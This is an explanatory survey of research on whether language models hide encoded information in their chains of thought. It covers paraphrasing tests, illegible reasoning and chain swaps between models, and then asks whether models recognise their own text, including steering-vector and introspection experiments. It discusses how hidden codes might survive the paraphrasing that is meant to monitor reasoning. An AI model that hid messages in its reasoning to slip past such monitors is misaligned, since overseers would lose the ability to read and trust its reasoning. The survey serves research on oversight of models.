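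Each of the two resulting models wrote its own solutions from start to finish, so neither had to continue text from another source. If the original solutions relied on a code that paraphrasing destroys, the model trained on paraphrases should do worse.

It did almost equally well on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Roger's replies to comments imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, whereas going without reasoning lowers the score by more than 50. He estimates that if paraphrasing breaks at least a fifth of any code, and losing a fifth lowers the score by 1.4 points, the whole code adds at most about 7 points. This assumes that performance falls in proportion to how much of the code is lost. Roger acknowledges that it may not, because a small part of the reasoning could provide most of the benefit.

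Roger also trained a weaker base model on solutions with randomly deleted words. Deleting 5% of the words reduced performance slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased solutions. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases lacked, deletions should have reduced performance more with the originals. Roger calls this evidence ambiguous, since base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text in any case.

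Roger's published examples also differ from the paraphrases in the study by von Recum and colleagues in that they replace doubt with blunter doubt, where the study's paraphrases tended to remove it. In one solution, the original model correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase has "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." This is a bad paraphrase, because nothing was wrong, but it still leads to a check. Performance held up in Roger's experiment, where the paraphrases kept the checks, but fell for most of the models in the von Recum study, where the paraphrases lost them. That fits the lost-doubt account, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

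The main weakness of Roger's method is that a paraphrase may preserve a code in another form. If the paraphrasing model consistently turned numbered lists into bulleted ones and bulleted lists into plain paragraphs, the new model could learn the translated code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) makes this its central objection and argues that paraphrasing can't reliably remove every type of code. When a code survives, both trained models learn it and score the same, as they would if there were no code. Roger tried to stop codes from surviving by giving the paraphrasing model rules for standardising the text and sampling its output with some randomness.

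Anthropic has since used the method on Claude Opus 4.6. Training on paraphrased reasoning again didn't compromise performance, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

### Reasoning that people can't read

Some models have produced reasoning that would look encoded to any reader. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek-R1 started a chemistry problem in normal English and later wrote phrases like "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" before giving a readable final answer. All the reasoning models except the Claude models sometimes did this.

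To find out whether the strange text was useful, Jose had another model grade each chunk of QwQ-32B's reasoning for illegibility. He then cut off the reasoning where it became hard to read and made QwQ answer immediately. Incorrect answers rose by 36%, so he concluded that the illegible parts were useful to the model.

A simpler explanation came up in the comments on his post. Cutting the chain at the first bad chunk also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later, and a model that has to answer before it has finished reasoning will make more mistakes. Jose repeated the test with chunks a tenth as long and got similar results. Smaller chunks place the cut more precisely, but the cut still removes all the reasoning after it.

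He also sampled 100 answers from QwQ for each question and compared the legibility of the reasoning with whether the answer was right. The average correlation was close to zero (0.06). If the illegible text were a code that made the model's reasoning especially effective, the less legible chains should have been right more often.

Much of the strangeness in R1's case probably came from the computers that ran it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no chain scored above 5. Accuracy also improved. On the questions where R1's reasoning had been least legible, its error rate fell from 78% to 48%. Because R1 answered more accurately when its reasoning was more legible, the gibberish is unlikely to have been a code that helped it reason.

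Jose found this convincing and conceded that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. He thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the hosting company, but he isn't confident. So the 36% figure still stands as a measurement, but it has at least two possible explanations.

A commenter also proposed a better test, which was to delete the illegible words and train a model on the cleaned chains, much as Roger did with paraphrases. The commenter gave 90% odds that performance would drop by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose reasoning is as hard to read as that of OpenAI's o3, but he never ran the experiment.

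### Handing the reasoning to another model

A private code should be of little use to a model that never learned it. Researchers can therefore test for one by giving the same reasoning, word for word, to a different model.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave each of five open-weight models complete chains written by the others, after another model had removed any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which tests clinical calculations based on patient notes, sharing a chain raised agreement between two models from 25% to as much as 66%. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so the chains clearly influenced their answers.

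Averaged over their five models, accuracy was 32.0% when a model used its own reasoning chains and 32.6% when it used chains from the other four. Differences in ability cancel out in this average, as in the chain swap by von Recum and colleagues. OpenThinker-7B scored 24% with its own reasoning and 44% with that of GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different company, so it could use whatever was helpful in those chains.

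This is fairly good evidence against private codes in these five models. However, at least three of them are based on Qwen models and might share habits. GPT-OSS isn't based on Qwen, though, and its chains helped the other models most on average. Accuracy was also low throughout, and with only 100 questions, a small advantage for a model's own wording could easily go unnoticed.

Partial chains of reasoning are harder for models to use. In Li and Goyal's tests, models often failed to return to a problem after a distraction (low *recoverability*), and a stronger model's opening steps rarely helped them with maths problems they couldn't solve alone (low *guidability*).

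The simplest explanation for the low guidability is that the maths was too hard for these models and that they are bad at judging help. When each model had its own set of hard problems, it solved 20 to 35% of them with help. On average, 19% of the partial solutions already contained the correct answer, and the models often failed to recognise it, rejected it and went off in a wrong direction. Low guidability would also be expected if strong models wrote in a code that weaker ones can't read, but that can't explain why a model rejects a correct answer it has been shown. Coding scores were also much higher, mostly 20 to 50%.

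In the recoverability test, distractions did the most damage at the start of the chain, where models usually just restate the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph and put the distraction after it, average recoverability rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. The restatement helps the model return to the problem even though it adds no information, since the question is already in the prompt. Losing a passage can therefore hurt performance even when the passage contains no hidden information.

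They also trained small models on correct solutions from three different teacher models, and found that the small models picked up more than the solutions. Those trained on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, which recovers badly from distractions, also recovered badly, even though they scored about as well as the others on ordinary maths. Further training with reinforcement learning closed the gap. The small models seem to have picked up a habit of reasoning, such as how readily to backtrack, rather than a hidden message in the text.

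### Other causes of the same drop

Hidden information is only one of several explanations for a drop after paraphrasing. The loss of doubt is another, and it needs no code.

Paraphrasing can also remove ordinary details. Lanham and colleagues give an example in which the original reasoning concludes that being waves is the "only" similarity between light and sound, and picks choice (C). The paraphrase omits the choice and the word "only", and ends by emphasising how much the two differ. A model that continues from the paraphrase has less information, but any reader of the original could see the details that were lost.

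Unfamiliar text may be the hardest of these to rule out. In an exploratory test, Roger asked the model to divide its reasoning into tagged blocks, and accuracy on MATH fell by 7% without any paraphrasing. That is several times the gap he found after training on paraphrases. A researcher who also paraphrased each block could easily have mistaken this drop for evidence of a code.

Von Recum and colleagues found that late paraphrases did the least harm. This also makes hidden information less likely, because a late paraphrase should destroy most of any code in the wording, but it isn't conclusive.

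Having the model paraphrase its own chain of thought in its own style wouldn't be enough, because a model that can read a code in its own wording might write the same code into the paraphrase. Resampling has the same problem, because the model still does the writing.

A round trip through two other models would be a better test, though none of these studies ran one. One outside model would turn the chain into plain prose. A second, which has seen examples of the original style but not this particular chain, would turn the prose back into that style and put expressions of doubt where the original had them. The researchers would check that no facts had gone missing and that the result had about the same perplexity as the original, both overall and at the least predictable words. If accuracy returned to the level of an unedited chain, the original drop came from style, doubt or missing detail.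 If it stayed low, hidden information would become the leading explanation. The procedure should also lower the accuracy of a model with a known code, such as the ones Liu and colleagues trained. If it doesn't, the round trip may be leaving codes intact.

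## How well models recognise text they wrote

If models favoured their own reasoning because it is theirs, they would need some way to recognise it. The experiments with paraphrased and exchanged chains don't test this, because they only measure the model's later performance. Other researchers have directly asked models to identify their own writing, mostly using finished text such as essays, stories and code. Until recently, models did poorly. The newest models are very good at recognising styles, but there is little evidence that they recognise their own better than others.

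### What each kind of test can be fooled by

In the simplest test, researchers show a model a single text and ask whether the model wrote it. The results are hard to interpret because some models answer "yes" much more often than others, whoever wrote the text. Suppose a researcher tests two models on 300 texts each, 100 by the model itself and 200 by others. Model A always answers "no". Model B answers "yes" for 60 of its own texts and 80 of the others.

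| | Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 100 | 0 of 200 | 66.7% | 50% |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 | 60% | 60% |

Model A looks more accurate even though it can't tell the texts apart at all. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the score on the model's own texts and the score on everyone else's:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{c + (1 - f)}{2}$$

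Here $c$ is the share of the model's own texts that it labels as its own, and $f$ is the share of others' texts that it labels the same way. For Model B, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.6)/2, or 60%.

Guessing gives 50%, however often the model says "yes".

Real models behave like Model A. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested five models on short Python programs, a third of which were written by the model being tested. GPT-5 labelled none of 1,668 programs as its own, yet its raw accuracy was 61 to 66%. Another model correctly labelled 97% of its own programs, but its raw accuracy was only 40% because it also labelled most of the others as its own. Balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58% for every model on every set of problems.

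Researchers can avoid reluctance by showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote. But the model can then base its choice on any visible difference, such as length, polish or formatting. Some models also favour whichever text comes first or last, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders.

To name a text's author from many candidates, a model must also have learned the candidates' names. A model could recognise its own text and still fail because its training data ended before its name was published. A model that mostly names famous companies will also do well on those companies' texts without much skill. Small details of the prompt can also affect scores. In an early version of their test, Barkhordar and Thapa listed two authors' names in the same order as the two programs, and most models scored 86 to 99% from the order alone.

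In the last format, which is closer to the editing experiments, the model has to find a passage that someone changed in a story it wrote. It may succeed because the passage clashes with the surrounding plot or tone, even if the model can't recognise which of the two styles is its own.

### Picking the best answer

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based the test in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* on the security questions banks use to verify customers. They had ten models write questions whose answers should help a model recognise itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

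To compare tests with different numbers of options, they assumed that a model gives every answer a random score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and the score for its own answer has mean $X$, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With two options, the model is right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

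where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $X$ is 1, this gives 76%. The same model would be right only about 49% of the time with five options, so these two results indicate the same ability. For many of the models, the converted scores did agree fairly well.

Several models scored above chance, but others scored well below it, which guessing would not explain. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, for example, both mostly chose the answer by Opus, the stronger model. Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they *preferred*, instead of which they had written, the results were similar. They concluded that the models pick the answer they think best, whoever wrote it.

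They suggest that this happens because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a model may treat any good answer as something it would write. This conjecture would explain why models from different companies agree on which answers are best.

Some answers also had openings that gave away which model wrote them. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a half-refusal before answering. In the test with answers of up to 100 words, Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when the answer had such an opening and 62% when it had neither an opening remark nor a refusal. The 62% might reflect genuine recognition, but Opus was also one of the strongest models in the test, so choosing the best answer would produce the same result.

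### Near-chance results in 2025

Models appeared even worse at recognising their own text in a larger naming test. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts.

With ten possible authors, a model that always answered "no" to "did you write this?" would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was lower, at 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Most models rarely answered "yes", and DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never did. But GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of all the texts. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

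A score below 90% isn't good evidence that a model can't recognise its own text, though. Model B from the example has some ability, but it would score only 60% here because it is right about 60% of its own texts and 60% of everyone else's. The results mainly show that the models' answers followed a general willingness or reluctance to claim text.

When asked to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models, the models were right about 10 to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. GPT and Claude models received 94% of the guesses on short texts and 98% on long ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. The reasoning traces suggest that models associated good writing with the best-known families. In one trace, GPT-5 dismissed itself as a candidate because "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet". A naming test can't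 distinguish this kind of mistake about a model's own name from a failure to recognise its style.

The test with altered stories gave a more positive result. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) used six models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, the same or a different model changed part of it, and the original model had to identify the changed part. Accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. One model could be good at finding a second model's edits while the second was bad at finding the first's. Longer stories made the task harder, as did changes near the beginning or end.

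These results were probably better because the unedited part of the story gives the model a sample of its own style to compare with, whereas in a yes/no test it has to recognise that style without a sample. This also makes them only weak evidence of self-recognition, since an attentive reader who had never seen the author's work could find a clumsy insertion in the same way.

### Why the studies disagree

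Other researchers in the same period reported much better self-recognition. For example, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often pick out its own summaries. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain these conflicting results by testing up to 21 models in several formats on four kinds of text, including code and summaries.

Recognition depended heavily on format. Models generally did better with a pair of texts than with a single text. They also did better when the text appeared in the user's message than in their own earlier turns.

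As in the test with security questions, quality was the main confound. St. Amand and colleagues measured it with Elo scores from a public site where people vote on which of two models answered better. When both texts appeared in the user's message, recognition rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which the model judging them outscored the other model. Models easily recognised their own text when it was paired with a weaker model's, but often failed to when it was paired with a stronger model's.

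Quality doesn't fully explain the results, however. Against an author with an equal rating, estimated accuracy in that format was still above 50% for 21 of 23 models. This may be real recognition, but the study doesn't control for length, and models with equal ratings can write answers of different lengths.

The format with a single text in the model's own turn is probably the most relevant to reasoning, because a model encounters its earlier steps in the same way. It was also the hardest format, with every model's estimated accuracy within five points of chance against authors with equal ratings.

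The code study by Barkhordar and Thapa shows that a model's success at recognising its own programs can depend heavily on a simple cue, their length. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to pick its own program from a pair, it was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% against GPT-5. Haiku's programs were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 combinations of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was longer.

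They then removed comments, standardised the layout and replaced most variable names with generic ones. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 82% to 45%. An ordinary classifier that the researchers had trained on labelled examples still got 94% of the same pairs right. So the stripped programs still contained plenty of evidence about which model wrote them, but GPT-5 didn't use it when asked.

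The code study also shows that a low score doesn't always mean a model can't tell styles apart. When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked which of two programs came from Claude Opus 4.6 and which from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it identified Opus's program only 8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model could tell the two styles apart but swapped their names. Barkhordar and Thapa think it may have associated Claude with documentation, which Haiku nearly always wrote and Opus 4.6 almost never did.

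### Naming the lab behind a text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues repeated the naming test with much newer models in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026). They collected about 2,500 stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies. Five models then had to name the author of each text and list the features that pointed to their answer, with no tools, examples or list of candidates.

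The table shows how often each reader named the right company.

| Reader | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight companies | Texts from the reader's own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% |

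The best models can now recognise text from the three largest companies' models almost perfectly, on a harder task than picking the source from a list. This makes the pessimism of 2025 about whether models can tell each other's styles apart out of date. A bias towards famous names can't explain the result, because a model still has to choose correctly among the three.

The readers also largely agree on which traits identify each company's text. They associate GPT with hedged claims and no comma before the last item of a list; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with stacked adjectives and invented quotations.

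However, the readers still name the large companies too often. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, largely because it also attributed many texts by other companies' models to Anthropic. The readers also still confuse some companies' models with each other. The three best readers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think distillation may have passed Claude's style on to Kimi K3, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

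The readers also cannot tell recent versions apart. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 was one of those 24 models, so it never correctly named itself. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. The readers usually named an older model from the same company instead.

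### Knowing a style and knowing one's own work

A model could recognise its own text by its style, as a trained detector or a well-read critic would, or through some special access to its own authorship that an equally skilled reader would lack. Only special access would make recognising its own text different from recognising anyone else's.

Models can often identify a text's author using only knowledge available to an outsider. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name human authors, and Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names. The model has no special access to what a stranger wrote, so it must have combined clues from the text with what it had learned about researchers in training. Accuracy depended heavily on familiarity with the author. Opus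 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it reported knowing well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

If models also had useful special access, each should identify its own writing better than other good readers do. Desai and colleagues found no such advantage. The three best readers were slightly worse at identifying texts from their own company than texts from the other two large companies. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on OpenAI's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything.

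Opus 5.5 named Anthropic as the source of 84% of its own texts, whereas Fable 5.2 did so for 97% of them and Gemini 4 Argon, from a competing company, for 96%. Almost all of Opus 5.5's mistakes on Claude's writing were on texts it had written itself.

A possible reason is that a model's training data mostly dates from before the model existed, so it contains many examples of older models' writing but few, if any, of the model's own. Both models that did better also came out after Opus 5.5 and may have been trained on more recent text. But novelty can't fully explain the gap, because Opus 5.5 was very good at naming the company behind texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were also newer than its training data. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 74 texts by Opus 5.5.

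Models may still have special access to whether they wrote a text. A model is, on average, the best predictor of text sampled from it, as long as it has the same context and sampling settings. It therefore has information that could help it recognise its own text, such as the extra confidence that G. and Lindsey measured. The poor results above suggest that models make little use of this information when simply asked who wrote a text.

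The usual tests may also remove the clues such access would need. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which includes a self-recognition test, describes the task as attribution without memory, because the model can rely only on statistical patterns in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another mechanism, in which the model compares its output with what its internal activity shows it was going to produce. That comparison makes much more sense for text in the model's own turn, after the conversation that led to it, than for an essay pasted into a new conversation.

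Training can also teach a model to claim a style as its own, whether or not it is. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to pick out their own text, and the skill mostly carried over to formats and topics that weren't in the training. They then trained two of the models to claim a *different* model's text, and that carried over as well. A model that correctly claims authorship may therefore have learned only to claim that style.

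### What carries over to chains of thought

None of these studies uses chains of thought as its main material, and it isn't clear whether chains would be easier or harder to recognise than finished answers. They are often long and full of verbal habits such as "okay" and "wait", which should make them easier to recognise. But if recognition depends on how familiar a style is from training data, chains should be harder, because few people have published reasoning of this kind.

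A model that attributes better writing to itself might pick a tidy paraphrase of its reasoning chain as its own work over the hesitant original. None of these studies tested this, but the error would resemble Haiku's when it identified GPT-5's longer programs as its own.

Rewording also doesn't remove every trace of an author. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite human texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. For a set of private peer reviews, the share of authors that Opus 5.5 and Argon could name fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, the share that Opus 5.5 could name fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the content still identified the authors. A paraphrased reasoning chain likewise keeps the original steps in the same order. A model might therefore fail to notice the paraphrase either because it recognises its own way of solving problems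 or because it doesn't recognise its reasoning in any form.

Recognition is therefore a doubtful explanation for the lower accuracy that von Recum and colleagues found after paraphrasing. Their models were fairly small and saw a single version of the reasoning in their own turn, the setting where St. Amand and colleagues found the weakest recognition. Five of the nine models had also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If even the best readers mistake Kimi K3 for Claude, those five may have R1's style rather than a recognisable style of their own.

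## What happens inside a model when it reads its own text

A model that can't pick out its own text when asked may still process that text differently from other text. Information can be present in the earlier steps of the model's computation without affecting its answer. Researchers look for such a difference in the model's activations.

A language model is a stack of layers (Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, has 32). For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. The model predicts the next token from the final values.

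Researchers can treat this list as a point $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that goes with some property of the text, such as cheerfulness. The usual method is to average the activations over many examples with the property, do the same for examples without it, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The result is a *steering vector*, $v$. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, often pushes the model's behaviour towards the property. This tests whether the direction *can* change what the model does. Researchers can also remove the component of $h$ along $v$ to test whether the model normally depends on that direction.

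### A direction for authorship

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "I wrote this". They first had to show that the model could recognise its own text. They had it write summaries of articles and continuations of existing texts, then showed it one text at a time, with the writing instructions and the source, and asked whether it had written that text.

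The model might be reluctant to answer "yes" in general, so they counted it as right if it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's text for the same task. Guessing would score 50%. The table compares the chat model with its base model.

| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
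| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of existing texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model recognized its own text better than chance on everything except the Wikipedia texts, while the base model performed at chance on all of them. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned during its later training what its own output looks like.

The model may only have learned what chatbot output looks like, though. In a second test, it had to pick its own text from a pair, and at first it often succeeded even when another AI model had written the other text. It was partly relying on length. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from a human's, but it mostly lost the ability to tell its text from that of other AI models.

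Perplexity would have been a much better cue than the ones the model used. In the continuation task, the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so the model could have scored almost perfectly by always claiming the lower-perplexity text. But the perplexity gap hardly predicted its choices. Correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.16 across all types of text and all comparison authors, and most were positive. They would have been clearly negative if the model had been claiming low-perplexity text. So overall perplexity doesn't seem to drive this model's explicit claims of authorship, even if it affects how models *rate* text. A few telltale words could still drive those claims without changing perplexity much, because perplexity is averaged over the whole text.

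To find the vector, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which the model had correctly said whether it wrote each text. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from those for the model's own. The most useful difference came from the last token before the model's answer. They also removed any part of the vector that stood for answering "A", "Yes" or "I", because that part could change the answer regardless of authorship.

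Adding the vector about halfway through the layers made the model claim every text, including those by humans. Subtracting it made the model disclaim every text, including its own. It also worked in open conversation. When asked who had written a news article about election lawsuits, the unmodified model suggested a journalist, and the steered model answered "I think that I wrote this!" On an unrelated yes/no task, adding the vector at the most effective layer had no effect, so it doesn't just make the model more agreeable. (Subtracting it had a modest effect.)

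These results could mean only that the vector controls what the model answers. To test this, Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector to the tokens of the text while the model was reading it, but not at the position where the model answers. This still changed whether the model claimed to have written the text. It also changed which of two texts the model picked as its own, a choice in which neither answer means "yes, I wrote it".

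The vector can thus strongly influence the model's answers, but the model relies on it only partly. Removing it at the answer position lowered the probability of the model claiming a text as its own from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. Removing it from the texts made the model less sure of the right answer in only 53 to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from a change with no real effect. The model must therefore get most of its information about a text's style from something other than this vector.

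The texts that activate the vector most are cheerful and conversational, while those with activations in the opposite direction are unpleasant or technically complex. The vector seems to represent "sounds like a friendly chatbot", which the chat model has learned to associate with itself. The base model's activations also lie further along this direction for the chat model's texts than for human ones, but this doesn't affect its answers.

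A chain of thought about a maths problem is technical, so it might even fall on the "not mine" side of this vector. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test reasoning chains, and their model predates the kind of training that produces them.

### More confidence on its own text

Models are more confident when they read their own text, and G. and Lindsey could detect this without asking the models about it. Five models from different companies answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then each read all the answers. All five were most confident on their own answers, so the effect can't just come from one model writing unusually predictable text.

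The gap in entropy between a model's own answers and the others was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with about 2 billion. The models in the paraphrase study had at most 32 billion, so the signal may be weak in most of them. The gap also depends on training. The base model of OLMo-3-32B didn't show it. It appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and later training stages extended it to other positions.

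However, a model doesn't need to recognise its own text to be more confident when predicting it. Its own text contains few words that surprise it, and unsurprising text might make any model more confident about what comes next. G. and Lindsey tested this by adding a single token to a fixed context and varying how likely that token was. The more surprising the token, the higher the entropy of the next prediction, even for a base model reading web pages. They also found a direction in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's activations that tracks surprise, and steering along it raised or lowered the entropy.

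Surprise explains part of the gap without reference to who wrote the text, but not all of it. At the start of a chat reply, entropy fell even when the added token was exactly as surprising as expected.

They also found something closer to an internal mark for the model's own text. The same Llama model read conversations containing either its own replies or replies by a small Qwen model. Its activations tracked surprise and entropy in both cases, but the directions for its own text were nearly unrelated to those for Qwen's. This might be a way of keeping the two kinds of text apart. But Qwen's replies also differed in content and probably in quality, so the directions could reflect those differences rather than who wrote the text. Steering along the entropy directions for the model's own text also had almost no effect on its output, so it is unclear whether the model uses them.

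G. and Lindsey suggest that explicit answers about authorship don't depend on surprise. If so, that may explain why perplexity predicted so little in the earlier study. But the two studies used Llama models of very different sizes, and their questions were about different things.

### Disowning an inserted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied how Claude models answer when explicitly asked about a word they didn't choose. The model reads a sentence, and the user asks for the word that comes to mind. Lindsey fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident.

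Lindsey then tried to make the model accept the word as its own by changing the model's activations. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He added this vector to the activations at the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model then disowned "bread" less often. It tended to claim that it had meant to say the word and to make up a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind.

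He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and included two controls. Adding the vector for a different random word didn't have the same effect, so the change depended on the vector matching the inserted word. Adding the matching vector *after* the inserted reply didn't have the same effect either. Of the nine released Claude models he tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in how often they disowned the word, and many of the others showed smaller drops.

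The scoring is slightly generous because Lindsey didn't count a reply as disowning the word if the model first claimed to have meant it and then backed down. In one example, the model claimed that it had meant to say "bread", then called its own explanation bizarre and backed down.

G. and Lindsey later did a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it after it had finished whether this had happened. In the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefilled openings such as "Haggis is", it assigned a probability of 56 to 99% to the answer "prefilled".

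They then replaced the activations the model had stored for the user's request (to think of a food, for example) with those from the matching specific request (to describe haggis). The probability fell below 1% in four of the five topics and to 16% in the other. When the model had generated its own choice of food, swapping in the haggis request had the opposite effect, and the model wrongly classified its reply as prefilled. This happened in all eight topics they tried.

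The swap worked even when it came after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when asked, rather than tagging text as foreign while reading it and looking up the tag later.

### Access or inference

Lindsey describes two ways a model might detect that "bread" wasn't its own output. It could check its earlier predictions, which the activations at earlier tokens partly record. Or it could reread the sentence and work out what it would have written, much as an outsider would. He thinks Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 use their earlier predictions at least in part, because changing the earlier activations changes their answers.

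That result is inconclusive because the injected vector would affect both routes. When a model refers back to a sentence, it uses the activations stored there instead of rereading the letters. If those activations now contain "bread", recomputing what the model would have said will also make "bread" a reasonable reply. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, to make sure that the injection hadn't overwritten it. But the activations can preserve the words of a sentence and still associate it with something new.

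The haggis experiment has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. After the swap, the model is in effect processing a request to describe haggis. Even a reader who didn't know what the model had planned to write would accept "Haggis is" as a response to that request and be suspicious of an answer about pizza.

Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a model would have to spot words inserted into its response better than an equally capable model reading the same conversation. The two prefill experiments don't test this because they compare each model only with itself.

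*Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a related ability. In another experiment, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the model's activations, told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and had no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

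They suspected that the models might be inferring the injection. A model with "volcanoes" added to its activations predicts text about volcanoes, so it assigns low probability to an ordinary conversation and may infer tampering from the mismatch. To test this, they showed the altered model a conversation with *another* AI model, whose only reply was "Ok", and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. Nothing in the conversation suggested this, but the altered models often answered yes. Inference from the mismatch is therefore at least part of the explanation.

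The models still reported injections more often when the question was about themselves, by up to 51 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Llama. Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access to internal states, but they write in an appendix that they have since lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about another model was much longer than the one about the model itself. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the detection rate in the early layers was also low. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often didn't disappear. The results still give some support for direct access, but they depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

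The models were also bad at identifying the injected concept. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Any direct access the models have seems to reveal little more than that something is unusual.

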